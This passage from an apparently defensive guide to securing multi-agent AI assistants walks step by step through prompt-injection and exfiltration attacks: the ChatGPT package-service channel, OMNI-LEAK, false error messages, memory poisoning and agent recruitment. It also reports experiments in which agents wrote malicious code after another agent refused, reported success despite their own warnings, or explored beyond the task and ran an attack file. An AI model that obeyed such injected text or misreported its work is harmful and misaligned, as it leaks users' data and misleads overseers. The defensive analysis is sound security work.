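| Use authorisation at all | Optional | A server can follow the protocol and let anyone in |
| Request only the scopes an operation needs | Should | The Drive agent asks to read files, not to write them |
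| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Must | The Drive token is for the Drive server |
| Reject tokens issued for another server | Must | The Calendar server refuses the Drive token |
| Pass a client's token on to another service | Must not | The Drive server needs a separate token to call Google |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Should | A leaked token soon stops working |
| Replace refresh tokens as clients use them | Must, for public clients | An old copy of a refresh token becomes useless |

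A public client is an application that can't keep a secret of its own, such as a program on a user's laptop.

The ban on passing tokens along matters because a tool server often passes requests to another service. If it also forwarded the token it received, that service couldn't identify which program was calling. The protection works only if the authorisation server supports tokens tied to one recipient.

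These rules apply only to servers that the client reaches over HTTP. A tool server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the client takes its credentials from its environment instead. An assistant that uses a local file server may have none of the protections in the table, even though both programs follow MCP correctly.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the July revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client an explicit reference, which the client returns as an ordinary argument. The reference passes through the model's tool calls and could reach someone unauthorized, so the builder shouldn't treat it as proof of identity. The server has to use the token to verify identity on every request.

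A newer MCP extension, which the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable, lets an organisation grant access to tool servers centrally through its own login system, so employees don't have to approve each connection. The servers are already connected when employees first log in. Central control makes it easier to forbid broad grants, but it also means a bad default affects everyone at once.

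*MCP's Auth Hardening*, a review of the protocol's release candidate by the security company Tigera, lists agent identity, authorisation of individual requests, delegation and audit as outside the specification, which leaves them to the builder. This is a serious gap for a system of several agents, because if the Email, Calendar and Drive agents share one client and one token, a tool server can't distinguish their calls. The builder has to give each sub-agent its own token and make the software record which sub-agent made each call.

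Tabata (2026) also points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a deployment can involve several clients, servers and organisations. A builder who has secured the link between the assistant and the Drive server still has to ask what that server does with the files.

### An orchestrator's effective reach

In the office assistant the orchestrator has no tools, so an access list for each agent would show it as the least powerful of the four. But it can tell the Email agent to send a message and the Drive agent to read a file. The definition by Peters-Gill and colleagues of a tree of agents, with Tᵢ for the tools of agent Aᵢ, makes it easy to write down everything an agent can cause. Its effective reach is

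R(Aᵢ) = Tᵢ ∪ R(all the children of Aᵢ),

where the second term joins the reach of every agent that Aᵢ may call. An agent without children reaches only its own tools. In the original office assistant the three specialists reach 9, 7 and 8 tools, so the orchestrator reaches all 24. Dividing the tools among specialists did nothing to reduce this number. Removing 19 tools reduces it to 5.

If another team adds an archive agent below the Drive agent, with a tool that deletes old files, the formula gives the orchestrator a reach of 6 tools instead of 5. This happens even though nobody has changed the orchestrator or its permissions. Whoever approves a new sub-agent therefore also has to review every agent above it.

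Effective reach is an upper limit, because a sub-agent may refuse an instruction or the software may block a call whose recipient isn't on the list. An assessor should subtract the operations that software blocks but still count those the model is supposed to refuse, since a model's refusal is at best likely.

Dividing access among agents does have some value. If a malicious file takes control of the Drive agent, that agent can search and read but can't send anything itself, though its report may still mislead the orchestrator. The division also seems to have little effect on performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared AgentDojo's single agents with their own orchestrated version on legitimate tasks. The average success rate across five models was 71.0% for the single agents and 71.7% for the orchestrated version, a difference too small to favour either.

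Containment works only if the sub-agents also have separate credentials. If all three share one token with every scope, a flaw in the Drive agent's tool software could let an attacker send email, even if that agent's tool list doesn't include email.

### Dangerous combinations

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's hidden instruction, fetch something private and send it to the attacker.

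Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta's rule is that the agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

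Willison's and Meta's rules differ in the third item. Willison's covers only sending data out, while Meta's also covers changes such as deleting a file. An agent that reads strangers' emails and private files, and can delete the files but not send anything, therefore passes Willison's test but fails Meta's. Meta's rule is more useful for the office assistant, because a cancelled meeting or a deleted file could matter as much as a leak.

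Applied to each agent alone, with the tools from the access table, the Rule of Two gives a misleading picture.

| Agent | Untrusted content | Private data | Changes or communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive agent | Yes, in files that other people wrote | Yes | No |
| Email agent | Only in its brief | Only in its brief | Yes |
| Calendar agent | Yes, in invitations from outside | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Only in sub-agents' reports | Only in sub-agents' reports | Only through sub-agents |
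| Whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Calendar agent is the only one that clearly fails the test on its own. A builder could split it into one agent that reads events and another that creates them. Every specialist would then seem to pass, but the system could still do everything it could before. The Drive agent would still read private notes that may contain hidden instructions, and the orchestrator would still pass text from those notes to an agent that sends email. The test has to cover all the agents that exchange information, which in this system means all four.

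Several changes would bring the whole system closer to the rule, but each has drawbacks. The assistant could leave the user to copy the summary into an email, send it and book the follow-up by hand. This is the safest option, but the assistant then does much less of the job. Saving the summary as a draft in Gmail offers less protection than it seems to, because Google's scope for managing drafts also permits sending. The assistant could instead read only files that the user wrote, but people paste text from outside into their notes.

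For this request, the fixed list of recipients is probably the best compromise. The system still has all three properties, so it still needs supervision under Meta's rule. But a hidden instruction that gets through can only affect a message to people who were at the meeting. The same list must also limit who can be invited to the follow-up, or an attacker could use the invitation instead.

Passing either test doesn't prove that a system is safe. An agent that reads public web pages and posts on the company's public account has no private data, yet a hidden instruction could make it publish a false announcement. The tests also depend on a correct list of what the system can reach. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, March 2026) described a path to the public internet from a part of ChatGPT that was supposed to be isolated, so a list that marked that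 part as unable to send information out would have been wrong.

### Connections that the access table doesn't show

An access table lists the permissions a builder grants, but the platform the agents run on may connect them in ways the table doesn't show. Researchers demonstrated this on two widely used platforms in 2026.

#### A shared service between ChatGPT's containers

When a ChatGPT task needs to run code, OpenAI runs the code in a container, an isolated environment that can't reach the internet or other accounts' containers. But the code sometimes needs extra software packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, OpenAI supplied these through an internal package service that all the containers could reach.

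The service let a container attach small pieces of text or data to a package, and any other container could read them. Check Point, a security company, used this to pass information between accounts:

1. The attacker's container left hidden instructions on the package service.
2. The victim received a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check the same place during its next reply.
3. ChatGPT read the instructions there, and retrieved email data through the victim's connected Gmail account.
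4. It left the data on the package service, where the attacker's container collected it.
5. The victim meanwhile got a normal answer to an ordinary question.

The researchers carried this out as a demonstration, and TechRadar reports no theft from real users. The attack required the victim to use the attacker's prompt or shared conversation. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that the channel no longer existed when Check Point completed its report, and that OpenAI confirmed retiring the package service involved. The report came out on 8 September 2026, according to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026).

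No change to the victim's Gmail permission would have removed the channel, but a narrower permission would have reduced what went through it. If no mailbox had been connected, the attacker could not have taken any mail, but could still have taken what the user said in the chat. The case also shows that a service everybody needs can complete the dangerous combination, even if nobody thinks of it as a way to communicate. Anyone assessing the office assistant should ask what its sub-agents share, including caches, logs and temporary folders, and whether one sub-agent can write something there that another can read.

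#### Edit rights on Google's agent platform

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building chatbots. Developers can add Python code to an agent through a feature called Code Blocks. The security firm Varonis found that a person with permission to edit one such agent could affect other agents with Code Blocks in the same project. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker could read live conversations, steal the data users shared, and make the bots send messages, including requests to re-enter a password.

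According to PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent*, code from all the agents in a project ran in the same environment by default. A permission that appeared to cover one agent's settings therefore gave access to the others' conversations.

The attack required permission to edit an agent, so the likely attackers were a malicious employee or somebody who had taken over a developer's account. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and had fully resolved the problem by June, before the findings became public in July. The company said it knew of no customer whose system had been compromised, and, as with ChatGPT, the weakness was demonstrated but no theft is known.

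Google Cloud's *Access control* describes a condition that limits an account to one named agent in a project. The setting is sensible, but it governs calls to the platform's interface and probably wouldn't have contained this attack, because the attacker's code was already running in an environment the other agents used.

For the office assistant, this means the access table should also include the people who can edit each agent. A developer who can edit the Calendar agent's code can do whatever that code can do, and on a platform like this one could also have reached the Email agent's conversations. Agents that handle very different data are safer in separate projects, and permission to edit any of them should be granted as carefully as permission to read the mailbox.

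### The theft of tokens at Composio

In May 2026, real users lost credentials held by Composio, which runs a platform that connects agents to services such as GitHub and Gmail and stores the tokens those connections need. In its bulletin on the incident, Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and a few to other services, some of them its own test accounts. The total of 5,042 was about 0.3% of active connections, which implies that Composio held access to roughly 1.7 million.

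According to Composio's account of the attack, the attacker tried many combinations of exploits until one gave a foothold in an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failing connections. The attacker then reached the automated systems that repair those connections, registered malicious tools, and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio executes its customers' tool calls. The monitoring tool's effective reach included everything it could get the repair systems to do, although it might have looked harmless in a table listing only its own access.

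The attacker probably also had access to a cache with 5,241 API keys, the passwords that customers' software uses to call Composio. Composio revoked them, then deleted every key that customers had created before the night of 22 May. Customers who hadn't made a new key by then lost service.

The theft of the tokens is well established, but how the attacker used them is less clear. While its investigation continued, Composio declined to say whether users' emails or project data had leaked. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that one Composio customer learned the breach had affected a small number of its own customers' GitHub tokens. Another customer, Mintlify, replaced the credentials that might have been exposed and found no sign of misuse. Its GitHub and GitLab connections had never gone through Composio, so this breach couldn't expose them.

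The bulletin does describe one use of stolen access, in which the attacker obtained some Composio employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into other internal systems. Those systems let people log in by clicking a link in an email, so anyone who could read an employee's mailbox could use the link. This is a good reason to give the office assistant's Email agent a credential that can send but not read email, because a thief who stole it couldn't open the login emails.

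Services have trouble detecting this kind of misuse because a stolen token looks the same to them as the legitimate application's own session. Arcade, which sells authorisation tools for agents, makes this point about another breach, in which attackers reached the software company Vercel through an outside application, Context.ai. Vercel's settings had allowed the application an "Allow All" grant, so its token could do whatever the Vercel employee's account could do.

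Composio has since restricted keys to the network addresses that each customer normally uses, which makes a stolen key harder to use from elsewhere. It also plans to let customers hold their own encryption keys. A company that builds the office assistant on such a platform can reduce its exposure further by connecting only the accounts it needs and using the narrow scopes in the table above.

A builder should find out in advance how to withdraw an agent's access. Composio warns that deleting a connection on its platform doesn't guarantee that the token has stopped working at Google or GitHub. It couldn't revoke some connections at all, though these were fewer than 5%. In some cases Google refused because a company's administrator had approved the application for everyone, and only the administrator could remove it. A builder can test revocation before launch by revoking a spare account's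 token and checking that the next request to the mailbox fails.

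## How an attack on one agent reaches the others

The Drive agent can't send anything, but the orchestrator uses its reports to write the Email agent's instructions. An attacker who misleads the Drive agent may therefore gain some control over the Email agent's tools and, because the orchestrator also directs the other agents, over the whole system.

### The confused deputy

Any component with legitimate authority, not just a server with a service account, becomes a confused deputy when somebody tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. Triedman and colleagues trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The deputy uses its own credentials and stays within its permissions, so a check of either finds nothing wrong. For example, the Email agent has permission to send the meeting summary. If an attacker gets it to send the summary to the wrong person, the mail service still receives a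 valid request from an authorised sender.

Delegated identity doesn't help when Alice's assistant reads a stranger's document and follows an instruction in it. Alice started the request, so every identity check correctly returns her name. To catch the attack, the checks would have to distinguish Alice's words from the stranger's, but the model receives both as one sequence of text.

The origin of an instruction is even harder to trace when a system has several agents, because each agent rewords what it has read before passing it on.

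### From a meeting note to an email

Suppose an outsider can edit the notes of Tuesday's meeting, or a colleague has pasted the outsider's text into them. The text includes an instruction to collect other documents from the folder and send them to an extra address. In the original office assistant, with all 24 tools and no limit on recipients, the attack could proceed like this:

1. The user asks for the summary, and the orchestrator calls the Drive agent to get the notes.
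2. The Drive agent opens the file. The hostile text enters its history as a tool result, with a label that marks it as coming from a tool.
3. The Drive agent writes its report. It may copy the hostile text, or it may follow it and present the extra recipient as something the notes require.
4. The orchestrator receives the report as the answer to its own question, without the label from step 2. It asks for the other documents and adds the extra address to the Email agent's brief.
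5. The Email agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user, gets what looks like an ordinary request and sends the email.

This failure is called boundary laundering. Text that the Drive agent should have treated as untrusted data reaches the Email agent as a trusted instruction. The Email agent can't detect the change, because it never read the file.

The attack can fail at several points. The Drive agent may ignore the instruction, or the orchestrator may notice that the user never mentioned another recipient. With the fixed recipient list, software would also refuse the extra address, but it wouldn't check what the email contains. If the outsider is the contractor, who was at the meeting, the same attack could add private material to an email the contractor is allowed to receive.

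### False error messages

An orchestrator that refuses to follow an instruction in the notes may still act on a report that a file won't open, because it has to respond to errors. Triedman and colleagues' attack exploits this by imitating metadata, such as an error message, instead of the data the user asked for.

In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake access error, with a message that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent passes the error to the orchestrator, which tries to fix it by telling a code-running agent to run the file. The code then gives the attacker control of the computer.

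Triedman and colleagues published these experiments in March 2025, using four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, Crew AI (with the two OpenAI models only) and MetaGPT. In the main test, a malicious web page led the system to download and run a file. They ran each combination of model and system 60 times, using two wordings of the user's request and three false errors.

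| System | Published average success | Average of the results by model | Older injection templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 67% | 0% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 64% | 70% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 58% | 77% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 53% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 49% | 0% |

The published averages put the web attack's success rate at 45% to 64%, but the paper's results by model give 49% to 77%. For AutoGen, the published averages for web pages exactly match the results by model for local files, and vice versa, so two columns were probably swapped, though it isn't clear in which table. Either way, the web attack succeeded about half the time or more. The system that ran its agents in a fixed order was as vulnerable as those with orchestrators, so the attack doesn't depend on deceiving a central agent.

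The older prompt-injection templates almost never worked, which Triedman and colleagues take as evidence that their attack is of a different kind. They tried only three of these templates, so other prompt injections might work.

#### Refusals that didn't prevent harm

When a user directly asked for the malicious code, systems running GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. With the web page, the same systems ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts. A builder who had tested only direct requests would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe. The Gemini models never refused a direct request and completed about 40% of them, so the attack didn't always need a false error.

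Sometimes an agent recognised the danger but the system caused harm anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which acted on that report and ordered the agent to run the code.

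One run needed no malicious request or web page. The user asked AutoGen to describe a harmless file. After doing so, the system explored the rest of the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

These percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the risk in a current system, because all four models are old and Peters-Gill and colleagues have since measured attacks on 2026 models with MultiAgentDojo. The way the attack spreads is less likely to have changed, because orchestrators still rely on sub-agents' reports to decide what to do next.

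### Shared memory and agents that recruit others

An attack introduced during one request can also affect later ones. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in July 2025, reproduces Triedman and colleagues' attack in Google's Agent Development Kit, then extends it with a web agent that can save user preferences. The agent visits a malicious page and falsely records that the user wants any code it finds sent to the code-running agent without being asked. When the user later asks about a different page that contains code, the web agent passes that code on. The user's second request contains no injected instruction, so examining that text alone would not reveal the attack.

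Trail of Bits also shows how an attacker can get around a check that is in the wrong place. In one demonstration, the web agent has a tool that uses a model to inspect text from the web, but the attacker puts the instruction in the web address, which the check doesn't cover. These working demonstrations show that the routes exist, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates for them.

Memory can carry an attack down the tree as well. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, study frameworks in which a running agent creates new sub-agents. If agent a creates agent b, let m(a) and m(b) be what each can remember. The rule they propose is:

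- With full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ m(a), so b may know anything a knows.
- With partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b), where σ(a, b) is the part of a's memory that a selects for b.
- With no inheritance, m(b) = ∅.

A framework that hands over more than the rule allows can copy a hostile instruction into every new sub-agent. Cai and colleagues built working attacks against OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, in its standard configuration. The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests the framework caused the weakness. They found three related problems: sub-agents with no resource limits, sub-agents with outdated copies of the parent's memory, and a sub-agent that could terminate its sibling. In the office assistant, the last problem could let a hijacked Drive agent stop an agent that was checking its work.

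A sub-agent that inherited all of its parent's memory would satisfy the rule even if that memory already contained the attacker's text. The rule limits how much memory spreads but doesn't make the memory trustworthy.

ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial platform for business agents, has had similar weaknesses. AppOmni, a security company, reported that injected text could make one Now Assist agent recruit others to carry out unauthorised actions, even with the product's protection features on. According to The Hacker News (2025), Now Assist by default put agents in the same team and made each one discoverable by the others when its developer published it. An agent with few permissions could therefore recruit one with more, as TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains. AppOmni has an interest in the finding because it sells software for monitoring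 such agents, but administrators can check the settings without that software.

### How OMNI-LEAK gets past access control

Naik and colleagues developed an attack called OMNI-LEAK to steal data the attacker has no permission to read. In their setup, an orchestrator directs an SQL agent, which queries a database, and a Notification agent, which sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and departments and a private table containing social security numbers. When a user without the required privilege asks a question, the SQL agent can't read the private table or even see that it exists.

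This defeats an attacker who simply asks for the numbers, however persuasive the request. OMNI-LEAK takes a different route:

1. The attacker puts hostile text in the public table, in a field for a department's name.
2. An employee who may read the private table asks a routine question, such as which department Mark works in. The SQL agent reads the hostile text while looking for the answer.
3. The SQL agent follows the text and retrieves the social security numbers.
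4. It returns them to the orchestrator, with an instruction to send them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator passes the numbers to the Notification agent, which emails them.

The access control works correctly throughout, because it checks the privileges of the person using the system, who is entitled to see the numbers. The attacker only has to leave the text in place until somebody with enough privilege asks a question that brings it up. Delegated identity, the better choice for the office assistant, has the same limit. Alice's assistant can't open the board's papers, but if Alice can write in a shared folder, a director's assistant may read her text while acting with the director's permissions.

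Naik and colleagues don't specify how the text gets into the database. They suggest the attacker could be a junior employee with permission to add records, or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically.

#### Results for five models

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks and combined each with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database. They repeated every combination ten times, and tested one set of attacks that used the database's structure and another that didn't. This gives

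10 × 5 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 3,000

runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the right address. The main measure is the expected number of queries per successful attack,

E = ⌈runs ÷ runs with a leak⌉,

where the brackets mean "rounded up". A lower E means a more vulnerable system. The table shows the range of E across the three database sizes.

| Model (all from 2025) | Attacker knows the database's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
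|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

An appendix gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini, which makes little difference. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the database's structure offers little extra protection. That seems right for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with GPT-4.1, the attacker needed two to three times as many queries when the structure was unknown.

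Claude Sonnet 4 had a perfect record against attacks that asked the system to email the private numbers, but not against attacks that asked it to copy them into the public table. When the database structure was known, Claude Sonnet 4 under an orchestrator leaked about once in every 9 to 12 queries in the copying attacks, a weakness that testing the email attack alone would have missed. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that its training made it wary of suspicious email addresses.

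#### Mixing strong and weak models

The orchestrator makes the plan and receives every report, so it is the obvious place for the strongest model. To test how this placement affects security, Naik and colleagues combined their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini.

| Orchestrator | Sub-agents | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 6 to 16 in all six conditions |
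| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two conditions; no leaks in the other four |

The six conditions combine each of the three database sizes with each kind of attack. With weak sub-agents, the strong orchestrator gave little protection, as E was at most a few times higher than when GPT-4.1 mini filled every role. Strong sub-agents prevented almost all the leaks, even under a weak orchestrator.

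The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 mini, as the SQL agent, paraphrased the hostile instruction and so hid its purpose. Claude Sonnet 4, as the orchestrator, might have recognised the original as an attack, but it received only the paraphrase. This suggests using the most resistant model for the agent that reads untrusted text. In the office assistant, that is the Drive agent, though its job is simple enough that a cheaper model might otherwise seem the natural choice. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and it changed the Notification agent's model along with the SQL agent's, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

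### Why a rate of 1 in 500 is still dangerous

The only leak from o4-mini came in one group of 500 runs, an attack success rate of 0.2%. Naik and colleagues point out that this rate could expose a company of 100 people within five days if each person makes one exposed query a day, for a total of 500. An exposed query is one by a privileged user that makes the SQL agent read the hostile text.

A leak isn't certain by then. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

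1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The probability of a leak passes 50% on the fourth day and reaches 95% after about 15 days. With GPT-4.1 mini, even an attacker who didn't know the database's structure needed only about seven queries, so a leak would probably occur within the first hour of an eight-hour day.

Each successful attack in the experiments exposed every social security number in the database, up to 100 of them, so blocking a second attack would have protected little.

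The probability of a leak depends heavily on the assumption of 100 exposed queries a day. If only ten of the employees have the necessary privilege, and only one in five of their questions touches the poisoned record, there are two exposed queries a day. The probability of a leak in five days is then 1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 2%. Giving fewer people access to the private table therefore lowers the risk, even though access control can't stop the attack.

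The attempts aren't independent either. Some questions may never trigger the attack, however often people ask them, while others may trigger it nearly every time. The published rates are also averages over ten attacks, and a real attacker would use the best one. Against GPT-4.1, when the attacker didn't know the database's structure, the attack that combined several kinds of persuasion needed 10 to 17 queries, compared with an average of 34 to 56 for all ten attacks.

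One success in 500 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 (a 95% interval). The attack could still work on Claude Sonnet 4, which had no leaks in 3,000 runs, because a true rate as high as 1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of producing that result.

### Fourteen ways into a six-agent system

OMNI-LEAK enters through a database, but hostile text can enter a system of agents at many other points. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, list 14 attack vectors and test them on a system that analyses financial documents, with an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They count an attack as successful if an agent does something outside its permitted role.

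| Where the attack takes place | Vectors and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions, 22%; posing as a privileged message, 18%; redefining the task midway, 16% | 19% |
| Results from tools | Poisoned documents, 48%; poisoned responses from external services, 44%; poisoned tool descriptions, 42%; altered data fields, 38% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in a response, 36%; imitation of system formatting, 34%; long responses that push out earlier instructions, 28%; requests to agents outside the plan, 26% | 31% |
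| The orchestrator's coordination | Sending work to the wrong agent, 32%; corrupting the combined result, 28%; preventing the work from ending, 24% | 28% |

The orchestrator is a named target of nine of the 14 vectors, more than any other agent. Rates are highest for tool results, the category that includes the poisoned meeting note.

Three features of the test raise these rates. Paul and Nandy ran every vector on three models and reported only the highest rate. They also revised attacks that failed in early rounds until they were more likely to work. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024. With 50 attempts per vector, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way, so the order within a category means little. The table is more useful as a checklist of what to test than as an estimate of how often attacks on a current system would succeed.

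Paul and Nandy also report that four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting their figures for each category by the number of vectors gives about 3.2%, a difference they don't explain. They credit cryptographic signatures on messages between agents, along with a record of each message's contributors, with cutting attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because injected text can't forge a signature. This is hard to accept in full, because a hijacked Drive agent doesn't need to forge one. It signs its misleading report with its own valid key, and the orchestrator correctly verifies that the report came from the Drive agent. Only the record of contributors could show that the report draws on a stranger's file, and it helps only if something acts on it.

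### Does a hierarchy limit the damage?

Arranging agents in a tree seems to offer some protection. In the system that Naik and colleagues describe, only the orchestrator has information about which agents exist. They argue that this limits the harm a compromised sub-agent can do to the rest. A hijacked Drive agent without information about the Email agent can't call it or tailor a message to it.

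OMNI-LEAK shows how little knowledge the attacker needs. The hijacked SQL agent had no information about the Notification agent either. It only had to pass the orchestrator a message that the numbers should go to a certain address, and the orchestrator delegated the task to the agent that could send them, as it normally does.

In another, more direct comparison, Naik and colleagues attacked an SQL agent that the user addressed directly, then the same agent under an orchestrator. In both cases the attack aimed to copy private data into the public table. The experiment covered five models, three database sizes and two kinds of attack, which gave 30 pairs of results. The system with the orchestrator needed fewer queries per leak in 23 pairs, more in five and the same number in two. Some of these differences come from only one or two leaks, and Naik and colleagues see no consistent pattern. Still,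 the results don't support the idea that putting an orchestrator above an agent makes it safer.

The damage also depends on which agent the attacker controls. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) compromised different agents in a hierarchy and measured how often the system complied with 159 harmful requests. The system complied with 19.50% when no agent was compromised and 52.83% when the agent that combines the others' work was. Compromising a single analysing agent raised the rate by much less. Each setup was run only once, but the gap is large. A hierarchy may limit the damage from a compromised specialist better than from a compromised orchestrator, which is another reason to worry about attacks that reach the orchestrator through a specialist's report.

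An attack on the planning agent can also prevent later checks from running. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports success rates of 81% to 86% for attacks that hijack this agent. The hijacked planner called fewer agents than usual, so the attack did not have to get past the ones it skipped. If an attacker persuaded the office assistant's orchestrator that the summary needed no review, the orchestrator would not call the reviewing agent, and even a careful reviewer would have no chance to catch the attack.

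Giving a sub-agent only one small instruction also has a drawback, because the sub-agent then can't judge whether the whole task is harmful. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) found that sub-agents often refused harmful work that the planner had approved, which made them a useful second line of defence. But the Email agent has no reason to refuse a bare request to send a document to an address. It might refuse if its brief also included the user's request, which was only for a summary to go to the people at the meeting. This is another reason to attach the user's original request to every brief.

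Private data can spread inside a hierarchy even when no attacker is present. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested systems with a coordinator and workers in 4,979 runs, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Private data appeared in the final output of 27.2% of multi-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of single-agent runs. The multi-agent figure rose to 68.9% when the agents' internal messages and shared memory were also counted. Data in an internal message may not have reached anyone outside the system, but any agent that reads the message can see it, including one that an attacker has hijacked.

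The tree removes some attack routes. If sub-agents can't call each other, an attacker who controls one has to go through the orchestrator to reach the others, which gives the system another chance to detect the attack. The default settings in Now Assist removed that advantage by letting agents on the same team discover one another. But even an orchestrator that sits between the agents is unlikely to detect an attack that a sub-agent has already paraphrased, as was the case for Claude Sonnet 4.

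## Keeping instructions and data apart between agents

A builder can avoid relying on agents to recognise attacks by dividing the work between two models. One model reads untrusted text, and only the other, which never sees that text, can choose actions.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use. It never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages.
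- The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools.
- The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores the results and passes them on.

The privileged model refers to content only by name. If the user asks for an email with a summary of the meeting notes, the work goes as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the notes. The controller fetches them, stores the text as $VAR1 and tells the model only that $VAR1 now exists.
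2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model orders an email with $VAR2 as its body, and the controller inserts the text just before sending.

If the notes contain an instruction to send the whole folder to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write text, and the privileged model never reads that text.

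Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "budget", "staffing" and "other". The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Any less restricted answer could contain an attack. For the same reason, Willison warns against chaining models together, because a hostile instruction can pass through several steps of processing and reach a model with tools. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user can defeat it by pasting a stranger's text into the request.

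### How CaMeL adds provenance and policies

The Dual LLM pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example from Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so a malicious instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it took only the steps the privileged model had planned.

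Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, addresses this weakness:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, before any tool has run.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires reading untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tracks the provenance of every value. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it, and it keeps track of which values derive from which others.
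4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. It can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

For the office request, a simplified program might be:

```python
event = find_event(date="2026-10-06")
notes = find_notes(title=event.title)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(recipients=event.participants, body=summary)
```

A policy could allow `send_email` only if the recipients come from the calendar event. If the program took an address from the notes, the address's provenance would include the notes file, and the interpreter would block the email or ask the user.

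The privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so the tool descriptions must state the exact format of each result. The quarantined model has an easier task and can be smaller, perhaps small enough to run on the user's own computer, in which case the company that provides the privileged model never receives the user's files. In the experiments by Naik and colleagues, using a weak model to read untrusted text was dangerous because that model also had tools. A quarantined model has no tools, but a weak one may still be easier to trick into writing a false summary.

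#### What control-flow integrity means

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the protection that CaMeL gives a single agent as control-flow integrity. The definition relies on a control-flow plan, which is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results they might return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow such a plan, and if the plan comes only from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may decide which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add new branches.

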